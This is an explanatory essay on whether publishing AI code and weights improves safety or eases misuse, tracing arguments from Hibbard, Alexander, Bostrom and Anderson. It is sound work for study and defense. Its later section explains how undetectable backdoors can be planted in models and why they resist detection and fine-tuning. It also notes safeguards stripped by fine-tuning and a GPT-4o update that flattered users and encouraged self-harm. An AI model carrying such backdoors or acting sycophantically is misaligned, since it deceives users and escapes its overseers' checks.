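# Does Publishing AI Code and Weights for Public Review Make AI Safer or Easier to Misuse?

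## The case for publishing, and what can be published

Open-source AI comes with the code, the information about training data and the legal rights that anyone needs to use, study, change and share it. Many developers publish only a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and keep the data and training code private. The result is called an open-weight model. Supporters of publication argue that it makes AI safer because outsiders can look for faults and abuses that the developer missed or hid. Opponents answer that people who want to do harm can download the same files, and that nobody can take them back.

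The argument for publishing predates the AI systems it is now applied to. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made it in *Open Source AI* (2008), a five-page paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He worried about what machines far more intelligent than humans might do, and that a small group of people might use them to take dictatorial control.

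Hibbard's case starts from the division of labor, in which people let experts make important decisions for them, as voters do with legislators and shareholders with executives. These experts may serve their own interests instead, and the usual protection is to let people see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that AI designers, and the officials and executives who control the money, act on behalf of all humanity "whether they like it or not", although neither law nor public opinion holds them to it. He expected the high stakes to create an intense temptation to serve themselves, so he wanted AI designs to be public.

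Hibbard also thought that more readers would find more errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed designing an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. Hibbard doubted that anyone could produce such a proof, because it would have to cover the physical world in which the AI carries out its intentions. Without one, he thought the next best option was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. Even if someone did produce a proof, publication would still be the best way to catch mistakes in it. He also expected openness to set a cooperative tone in politics, because the public would know that experts they trusted had a part in the decisions.

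Hibbard's evidence was thin, and he called it "anecdotal" himself. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, a program for drawing data in three dimensions, as open source, and none of the problems he had feared occurred. The users were generous and helpful, and their mailing lists saw some foolishness but no flame wars, while the community around a proprietary system in his own department was full of mistrust. This is some evidence about cooperation but very little about finding errors, since he gives no count of faults that outsiders found in Vis5D. It is also weak evidence about misuse, because a drawing program offers little to anyone looking to do harm.

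Hibbard anticipated the objection that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that well-meaning, competent builders should outcompete them and use their own AIs to stop the harmful ones. This works only if the well-meaning builders are ahead and have time to react. Hibbard expected both, because he thought that AI would probably appear first in a democracy, that democratic governments command more technological resources than anyone else, and that progress up to human level would be gradual. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details humanity has arguably done well to keep secret. He argued that an elite that uses a nuclear bomb destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, whereas using AI selfishly only makes it stronger.

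### Alexander's objection and the replies

OpenAI's founders gave much the same answer when they announced the organization in December 2015. Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs, controlled by many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked that idea within days.

Alexander imagined a race between two scientists, neither of whom wants AI for evil ends. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes unfinished work, Dr. Amoral downloads it, skips the testing and switches it on, so "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace for everybody. Alexander said this argument depends on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human intelligence to far above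 it too quickly for anyone to respond, and on such a system being hard to control. He granted that where progress is slow and control is easy, openness has a real benefit, because it prevents anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind emailed the essay to Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI read the essay and told Musk that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". So the best-known advocates of open AI at the time privately regarded openness as temporary, and the reason they gave each other for continuing it was hiring. OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange to defend itself against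 Musk's lawsuit, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails later reprinted the exchange from the court file of *Musk v. Altman* in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

Hibbard and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel meant it more seriously. In early 2016, they and three co-authors published a statement, "Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", and an accompanying petition. They pointed out that experimental AI systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions. If everyone could see how AI works, they argued, computer scientists around the world could look for such weaknesses and propose fixes, as programmers do for the open-source operating system Linux. They also asked for openness about what AI is used for, such as selling products, swaying voters or fighting wars. That is a separate request, because published code shows how a system works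 but may reveal almost nothing about what its owner does with it. In a mailing-list message that March, Hibbard described the aim more modestly as stirring up public opinion, and left open how transparency would come about. He guessed that inspection might depend on how much computing power a project used.

Hibbard replied to Alexander on March 16 in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He thought a hard takeoff unlikely because human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have and would already use them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for sudden improvement. It would also need time to learn about the world. The computing needs would make a secret project hard to hide, and governments with public support could find and stop it. Hibbard also asked how anybody would know that Dr. Good, a character in Alexander's essay,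 is good. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which lied about what its emissions software did and used trade secrecy to conceal it.

Goertzel conceded more in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, accepting that any given system might be safer in the hands of a chosen, well-meaning group. But he argued that openness also changes which system gets built, because a varied crowd of contributors without a commercial goal will notice risks that a company's staff overlook. He didn't claim his argument was decisive, and it wasn't, because almost everything on both sides was a forecast about the speed of AI progress.

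Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argued that giving algorithms to bad actors would help them only a little, and that they would expose themselves while gathering data. The paper quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, to the effect that data protects a company's lead and algorithms don't. This argument may hold for source code, but it is much weaker for weights. Weights are produced using data and computing power, so anyone who downloads them doesn't have to gather the data.

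### The parts of an AI system

Any assessment of openness therefore has to distinguish between its different kinds, as people in the 2016 debate quickly saw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), judged openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested that a developer of very advanced AI might publish the code that specifies the system's goal and withhold the code that achieves it. The public could then check the goal without getting a working system.

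Present-day systems don't divide quite so neatly, and their most important part, the weights, has no counterpart in ordinary software. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes. Nobody wrote those numbers or can read through them for mistakes the way a programmer reads code.

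Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training, and it can adapt a model to a neglected language or a hospital's records. It can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately. Goertzel counted forks as a point in favor of openness because a careful group can take the common code and perfect it, though a careless group can also fork the code.

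*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides such systems into parts and examines what outsiders gain from each. The table simplifies that division.

| Published part | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | Ordinary software faults, including openings for an attacker | How the model will respond, which depends on the weights |
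| Weights | Behavior under any test the outsider likes; the model's internal workings | Where a behavior came from |
| Training data | Bias, hate speech, private or illegal material; overlap with test questions | What the model actually learned from it |
| Training code | How the developer filtered the data and ran the training | The outcome, unless the outsider can afford to repeat the run |
| System instructions (standing text that the developer gives the model before a user writes anything) | What the developer tells the model to do or avoid | Whether the model obeys, and whether the live system uses the same text |
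| Test results, with the test questions and code | Whether the scores come out the same on a second run; gaps in the testing | Anything nobody tested |

Combinations of published components matter more than any single component. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that to learn whether a model amplifies a bias, researchers have to compare the bias in the data with the bias in the model, which they can't do with the weights alone. A model trained on the test questions will also look better than it is, and researchers can detect that overlap only with information about the training data.

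*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts model releases into three classes according to which of 17 components they include. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, final weights, test results and some documentation, so an open-weight release with thin documentation can fall short of it. These components are enough to use and modify a model, but not to confirm everything its producer claims. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing, so outsiders can debug the model and check the producer's claims. The top class adds the training data and the intermediate versions of the weights.

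In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the newest full statement of the case for openness, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still claim substantial benefits for published weights. These include independent audits for bugs, biases and gaps between what a developer says and what its model does. Several of the group work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, so they have a stake in the answer, though most of their document deals with risks.

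Publishing a part doesn't put it within everyone's reach, either, and often only people with a laboratory's budget can check it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors with the weights compressed, and $300,000 without compression. Renting hardware costs less up front, and some small models run on a personal computer.

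### Faults and misuse

Hibbard's hope and the objection to it concern different kinds of harm, but much of the debate conflates them. This distinction comes from an interview study of developers who worked on an open-source deepfake tool.

Implementation harm comes from a fault in the code, data or model that someone can fix without changing what the system is for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A chatbot doesn't need to do either, so OpenAI was able to return to the earlier version without changing what ChatGPT is for.

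Use harm occurs when a system works as intended but someone uses it for a harmful end. For example, people have fine-tuned open image models to produce sexual pictures of specific people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of harm from these models, which can run on a laptop or even a phone. A reviewer who reads every line of the code will find nothing to repair, because the software is meant to make realistic pictures on request.

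More readers can help with faults, but they can't directly help with misuse. Volkswagen's software is an exception, because it did exactly what the company wanted and readers of the code could still have exposed the misuse. Publication may restrain a developer who would otherwise misuse its own system, but it doesn't restrain a stranger who downloads a copy.

### From looking to installing

Even for faults, publication makes users safer only if someone examines what was published, finds a fault and reports it, someone fixes the fault, and users install the fix. These five steps make up the review chain.

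Each step can fail. People may not look for faults, because the project is dull or the hardware costs too much. They may look and miss the fault, especially if it is in the weights and the training data is secret. Someone who finds it may keep quiet, or may be an attacker who would rather exploit it. Whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more is a question for formal models. Repair can also be hard. Basdevant and colleagues note that there is no easy way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. And a user like Alexander's Dr. Amoral may switch the system on before these steps are complete.

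Losses compound from step to step. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it did, the whole chain succeeds for about one fault in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, but they show why a project can have many eager reviewers and still benefit little from them.

Open-weight models differ most from models hosted by their developers in how fixes get installed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Outsiders noticed what was wrong with GPT-4o without having its weights, and when OpenAI switched versions, users didn't have to install anything. OpenAI could not have replaced every downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b. More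 generally, Tse and colleagues say, a repair to an open-weight model works only if the developers who built on it choose to adopt it. Until they do, their forks and fine-tuned copies can keep the fault.

The closed arrangement also had a drawback, because OpenAI's users depended on OpenAI agreeing that there was a problem. With published code or weights, an outsider can prove a fault exists even if the developer denies it, and can sometimes fix it without the developer's help. White and colleagues cite the XZ attack of 2024 as a success for open review. Someone had planted a hidden entry point in a widely used open-source compression tool, and the community found it and reported it publicly.

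### Comparing like with like

For misuse, the fact that somebody did harm with a published model settles little, since the same person might have managed with something else. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
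2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defenses exist already.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The gaps didn't make those six studies wrong, but the studies couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on two risks themselves. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders both already had such tools. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people, because fine-tuning had made it easy to produce images that used to take skill. They expected these judgments to change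 as models improved.

The choice of baseline can change the estimate of marginal risk. A new open model may seem to add a lot of risk compared with web search, but will probably seem to add next to none compared with last month's open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. If ten releases each raise a risk by 5 percent over the one before, they raise it by 63 percent in all, even though each increase could have passed as negligible. A closed model is a fairer baseline for some purposes, provided that nobody assumes its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that a marginal-risk estimate isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because it leaves out the benefits.

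Nobody can run a fair test, on a whole project, of whether publication makes AI safer. That would require running the project twice, once published and once unpublished, with the same developers, money and users, and counting both kinds of harm each time. The test would have to start before the release, because Goertzel argues that people build differently when others can see the work. Comparing different projects is a poor substitute, because a public project with many known faults may be badly made or may just have had more people looking at it. The closest real example is a project that starts closed and then opens, which at least allows a comparison of before and after. For weights, this works only in that direction, because copies remain after the project closes again.

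## When public review should help and when it should not

People who expect public review to make AI safer are mostly generalizing from ordinary software and cryptography, and tend to quote one maxim from each.

Linus's law is the software maxim that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond (1997) stated it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he wrote more formally that with "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base" nearly every problem "will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Raymond reasoned that every extra person uses the program differently and brings different tools, so a bug that baffles its author may be easy for somebody else. Many people can also search at the same time with little coordination. Torvalds corrected him,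 saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

Raymond didn't claim that publishing code is enough to attract reviewers. The reviewers he had in mind used Linux and chose to work on it, and Torvalds kept them interested by releasing new versions, sometimes more than one a day. Raymond also left out attackers, who can benefit just as much when bugs are easy to find. His evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, along with a mail program he had run in the same style. This evidence fits his law, but it could also be explained by Torvalds being unusually good at avoiding bugs, which Raymond believed too. Researchers have since tested the law against records of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can exploit.

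The older maxim, from cryptography, dates to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One of them, as translated in Petitcolas (2023), *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, is that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The modern version is that security should rest only on the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

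Kerckhoffs's principle is to design a system on the assumption that attackers know how it works. It doesn't follow that the designer should publish the design, or that anyone will examine it if they do. The principle also depends on a key, a small secret that its owner can replace if it leaks. An open-weight model has no such key, because its safeguards and abilities are in the same file, which anyone can download. A safeguard that fails once an attacker has the weights was never secure by Kerckhoffs's standard, but knowing this doesn't help a developer who has no better safeguard.

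### Anderson's symmetry

Neither maxim settles whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that openness helps both equally in ideal conditions.

He started from the fact, already known to engineers, that a large program will run for 100,000 hours between failures only if people have tested it for at least that long. Testers find the easy bugs first. After *t* hours of testing, the bugs that show up much more often than once in *t* hours are mostly gone, and those that show up much less often rarely cause trouble. Progress slows because each remaining bug takes longer to find.

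To make this exact, suppose a bug causes a failure ε times per hour on average. It survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). In a large, well-tested program, Anderson's model puts the density of bugs with failure rate ε at about K/ε, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. In other words, there are about as many bugs that appear once in 10 to 100 hours as bugs that appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours. Adding up the failure rates of all the bugs that survive gives

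∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

with the sum running over all rates from zero upward. The program therefore fails K/t times per hour, and the average wait for a failure is t/K hours. If K is 1, then 10,000 hours of testing give 10,000 hours of running.

An attacker searching for a vulnerability is in effect one more tester, so t/K is also the attacker's expected search time. Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders had done their testing with the source code, the attacker's success rate would fall to K/(λt). But if the defenders also had to work without it, their *t* hours of testing would be only as effective as t/λ hours with it. Replacing *t* with t/λ gives K/(λ × t/λ), which simplifies to K/t, the same rate as if both sides had the source code.

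If openness makes defenders *d* times faster and attackers *a* times faster, the same formula gives an expected search time of d × t/(a × K). With K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the attacker still needs 10,000 hours if both sides become five times faster. If defenders become twice as fast and attackers five times as fast, the attacker needs only 4,000 hours. With those speeds reversed, the attacker needs 25,000. These speeds are made up to illustrate that the effect of openness on search time depends only on the ratio of *d* to *a*. A supporter of openness who shows that readers find bugs much faster with the source code therefore also needs evidence about how much faster attackers become.

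In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson objected to readers who took the theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. He compared it to a theorem that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount on average. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules helped the British and the Danes raise huge sums while the Dutch and the Austrians got very little. Theorems like these are useful because they identify the conditions worth checking. Anderson's result requires that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found.

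### Who looks, who reports and who installs the fix

People are selective about what they review. Anderson pointed out that testing is boring and that volunteers generally fix the failures that irritate them. He doubted that they would give Linux's smartcard drivers as much attention as a hostile government might. Work by the lawyer Yochai Benkler suggests a counterargument, that a large enough community includes somebody willing to do almost any job. But publishing a component only allows people to scrutinize it, and its safety depends on how much scrutiny it actually gets.

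Attackers also have an easier task, since they need only one bug and defenders must find that same bug first. Anderson's extreme case is a system with a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000, so the chance of having found the attacker's bug is about one in 1,000. Attackers have this advantage whether the code is open or closed, and a few more volunteers would barely reduce it.

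Reviewers' motivation also matters. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or students looking for glory. In the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who had no legal way to subscribe, worked hard to break the encryption. Openness may also lower K by improving the code before anyone tests it, because programmers who expect others to read their code take more care.

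Anderson roughly checked the model by comparing Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. Under the model, that extra use should have made Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, and he guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code and more effective testing. The inference is loose because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on who is looking as well as on how many exist.

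Finding a flaw does little good unless someone reports it and the vendor fixes it. Users of an open project may be more willing to report problems than Windows users, who, according to Anderson, just restarted the machine. But the economist Hal Varian showed that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, people contribute too little, since most of the benefit goes to others. Vendors can also be slow to fix the flaws that people report. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months' warning before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

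Delays in installing patches may have mattered most. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities that were already public and had patches available. Many customers had good reason to wait, because a patch can break a working system. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that if a program has a great many unrelated vulnerabilities, fixing one hardly makes the patched copies safer, while announcing it makes the unpatched copies trivial to attack. Automatic updates have since weakened his argument for a lot of software by shortening the wait, but it still applies wherever people have to replace their copies themselves.

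Bugs aren't always independent, either. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had examined, and this secrecy left faults in place. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more. The banks couldn't deal with the faults as fast as people exposed them, and the technology became largely ineffective.

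### From software flaws to AI research

The argument over GPT-2, a text generator, brought the language of computer security into AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version's weights for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for warning a vendor before telling the public. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published it to show that a malicious actor could do the same. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

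*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. So code helps less skilled attackers, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain only if they didn't already know about the danger, enough of them work on a solution, a solution exists, and it is easy to spread.

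Ordinary software vulnerabilities do well on these tests because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can get it over the internet. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing was normal in his field, computer security, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear research does worse still on these tests, since publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

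Shevlane and Dafoe placed much AI misuse toward the end where public review helps least, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects AI output offers only limited help. The developers of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that once a detector had filtered its articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. To detect cloned voices in time, somebody would have to monitor people's calls.

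Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument relies on analogies and a few examples, with no measurements, and leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing. It also mainly concerns people who intend harm. In an appendix on accidents, they note that the remedy for accidents is to fix the technology, which other researchers can do after publication. So the good results of public review in software may carry over to implementation harm in AI, even if they don't for use harm. Even that is uncertain for published weights, as a comparison of the main conditions shows.

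| What made disclosure work for software | Ordinary code in an AI project | A fault in published weights | Harmful use of a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can make a fix quickly | Usually | Sometimes, with more training | The model has no fault to fix |
| The fix removes the problem | Usually | Hard to confirm | Depends on defenses outside the model |
| The fix reaches the copies that matter | Often automatically | Only where users adopt it | No, because the misuser controls the copy |
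| Attackers would have managed without publication | Often | Less often, since weights expose weaknesses that are hard to find from outside | Depends on what other models they can get |

The third row matters most. When a criminal exploits a flaw in a web browser, the victim owns the faulty copy and wants the patch, but a criminal who misuses a model has their own copy. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that these criminals have every reason to refuse a safer version. The developer also can't rely on the defenses around a hosted model. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the weights can switch off a filter that came with them, and that no central operator can watch for abuse.

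### Bostrom on outsiders and races

Bostrom gave a more specific reason than Raymond's to want outside reviewers. Developers get regular, objective feedback about whether their system works, but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may correct that bias. They may also care more about safety than the developer's own staff do, because safety benefits everybody but earns the company little. If so, opening a project would help its safety work more than its other work. Bostrom added that if a group is exceptionally careful, less conscientious outsiders could instead dilute its focus on safety.

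He weighed this against the effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making an advanced AI controllable takes six months of extra work once everything else is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a rival a month behind would lose the lead. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower. This is the same problem as in Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but it requires only a close contest, not a sudden jump in intelligence.

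Bostrom also doubted the hope of OpenAI's founders that many AIs would keep each other in check. If the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw. Openness might produce more AIs and also make them more alike, and he couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

Bostrom concluded that developers should be open about safety techniques and goals, but that openness about code and science was riskier in the long run. A project could start open and close later, as Sutskever suggested to Musk in 2016. But Bostrom noted that a developer who can close at any time has not really promised to share anything, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. He called his analysis preliminary, and it concerns the final stages of a race toward superintelligence, so it is less useful for deciding whether to publish a particular model this year.

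### Faults that testing cannot find

Nobody can read weights as they read code, so reviewers have to test a model's behavior or study its internals. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models neither method will find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism planted to change the model's output when the input contains a secret signal.

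"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. It then charges applicants to tell them what to change. The bank can check the model's accuracy on real applications, but those will almost never contain the change that triggers the backdoor.

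One of their constructions works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its answer when details of the input form a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't find, in a feasible amount of time, even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This is an argument for publishing weights, because the guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who can inspect the model's internals.

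Another construction also defeats that reviewer. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, replacing them with rigged ones that look random. No efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights, the training data and those random numbers. A test is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

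Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. They assumed that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For the Fourier model, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, the problem is to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Cryptographers commonly assume that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. The theorem shows what a malicious trainer could do, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it to a real product.

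If inspecting the finished model can't settle the matter, checking how the developer trained it might. The client could supply the random numbers used in training, or several parties could generate them jointly, and the developer could then prove that it had followed the procedure. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. It also works only if the client knows which procedure to request, so it doesn't help people who download a model after it has been trained.

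Users could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed adding random noise to every input, which can mask the secret signal that triggers the backdoor if the user knows roughly how large that signal is. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. Further training isn't reliable either, because the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues based on digital signatures survive it.

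*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes 2024 work that extended the result to some neural networks and language models, even when the reviewer has the weights. The extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works while still letting it run. The method is far from practical and requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits, so an auditor is unlikely to find it in an ordinary chatbot.

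In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered a weaker attacker, who can only plant training examples that pair certain inputs with a harmful response. The model has to learn the secret rule for which inputs trigger that response from those examples. But anyone else with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for defenders to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

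Kaneko's result helps only a defender who already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, because it concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose trainer plants the backdoor through the random numbers or the weights, not through the training data. Somebody who slips bad examples into a public dataset is therefore more limited than a dishonest developer or anyone who alters a model and passes it on. Casper and colleagues warn that many people often alter an open-weight model and pass it on. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers find faults that are less perfectly hidden.

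### Withholding the most capable models

Seger and colleagues agree that open-sourcing has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. They argue for withholding models that match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks and could help someone build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. In 2023 they thought that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme of these risks, but that some models would in the near future. They recommended keeping those models closed "at least initially", until society had better defenses.

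Besides the difficulty of repairing published weights, they point out that fine-tuning may add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards, so tests on the original model don't establish what a fine-tuned version will do. Because so many products build on the same general-purpose model, a single flaw can spread to all of them. Publishing a dangerous model is also a harder mistake to correct than withholding a safe one, because the developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one.

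The case for full publication then depends largely on whether society can get the benefits of review without it. Seger and colleagues think it could get many of them if developers released a model in stages, gave researchers and auditors special access, and let the public take part in decisions about how the model is developed and used. If these arrangements find most of the faults, publishing the weights to everyone adds little safety and creates a risk that nobody can reverse.

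The best reply is that the developer still decides who gets access. A company may withdraw an auditor's permission for finding too many problems, and it may never invite the outsiders whose review would be most useful. Volkswagen would not have volunteered its emissions software for inspection. Seger and colleagues admit that their alternatives have shortcomings. Published weights also allow research that a developer might not permit or might never think of. Casper and colleagues, who include Seger, cite the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model close to the best of its time. They also count the wider spread of power over AI as a benefit.

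Critics can also argue that one developer's restraint may achieve little. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so another developer may soon release a withheld ability anyway, and the marginal risk of publishing it may be small. Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of this reasoning because if every developer publishes on the grounds that another will, everything gets published. They would have each developer ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. That standard is sensible if developers can act together, but it is less useful to a company whose rivals have already decided to publish.

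*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This would avoid a blanket rule, but someone would have to show before release that a model will remain safe even after strangers modify it, and Seger and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

A delay of 6 to 12 months can still be useful if defenders act on it. Software vendors need only about a month because they know they have to write a patch and release it. A year's warning about a model that helps people break into computers could be similarly useful, since defenders could fix many of the weaknesses it would find. The same warning would have helped much less with cloned voices, because people would still have trusted the voice on the phone.

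## How much AI projects publish and document

Public reviewers can examine only what developers publish. *Beyond the Binary* notes that people often call a release open when it contains only weights.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a similar definition for AI in October 2024. According to BigDATAwire (2024), the definition requires developers to publish the model's weights and settings, and the code for filtering the data and for training, testing and running the model. The initiative applies the same rule to single components, so weights published without the code and data information behind them don't count as open source, however permissive the license.

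The requirement for training data is looser. The developer has to describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", which BigDATAwire took to mean that the data itself can stay private. The Open Source Initiative's explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is stricter and lists "all legally shareable data" among the things to share.

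An engineer might manage to build a similar model from a good description of the training data, but a reviewer can't search a description for illegal images or test questions. The G7 countries' digital ministers took a position closer to the strict reading when they approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in May 2026. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a forum page from the organizers of a European open-source event, the ministers' open-source category requires developers to publish their data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible, in which case they must describe what is missing.

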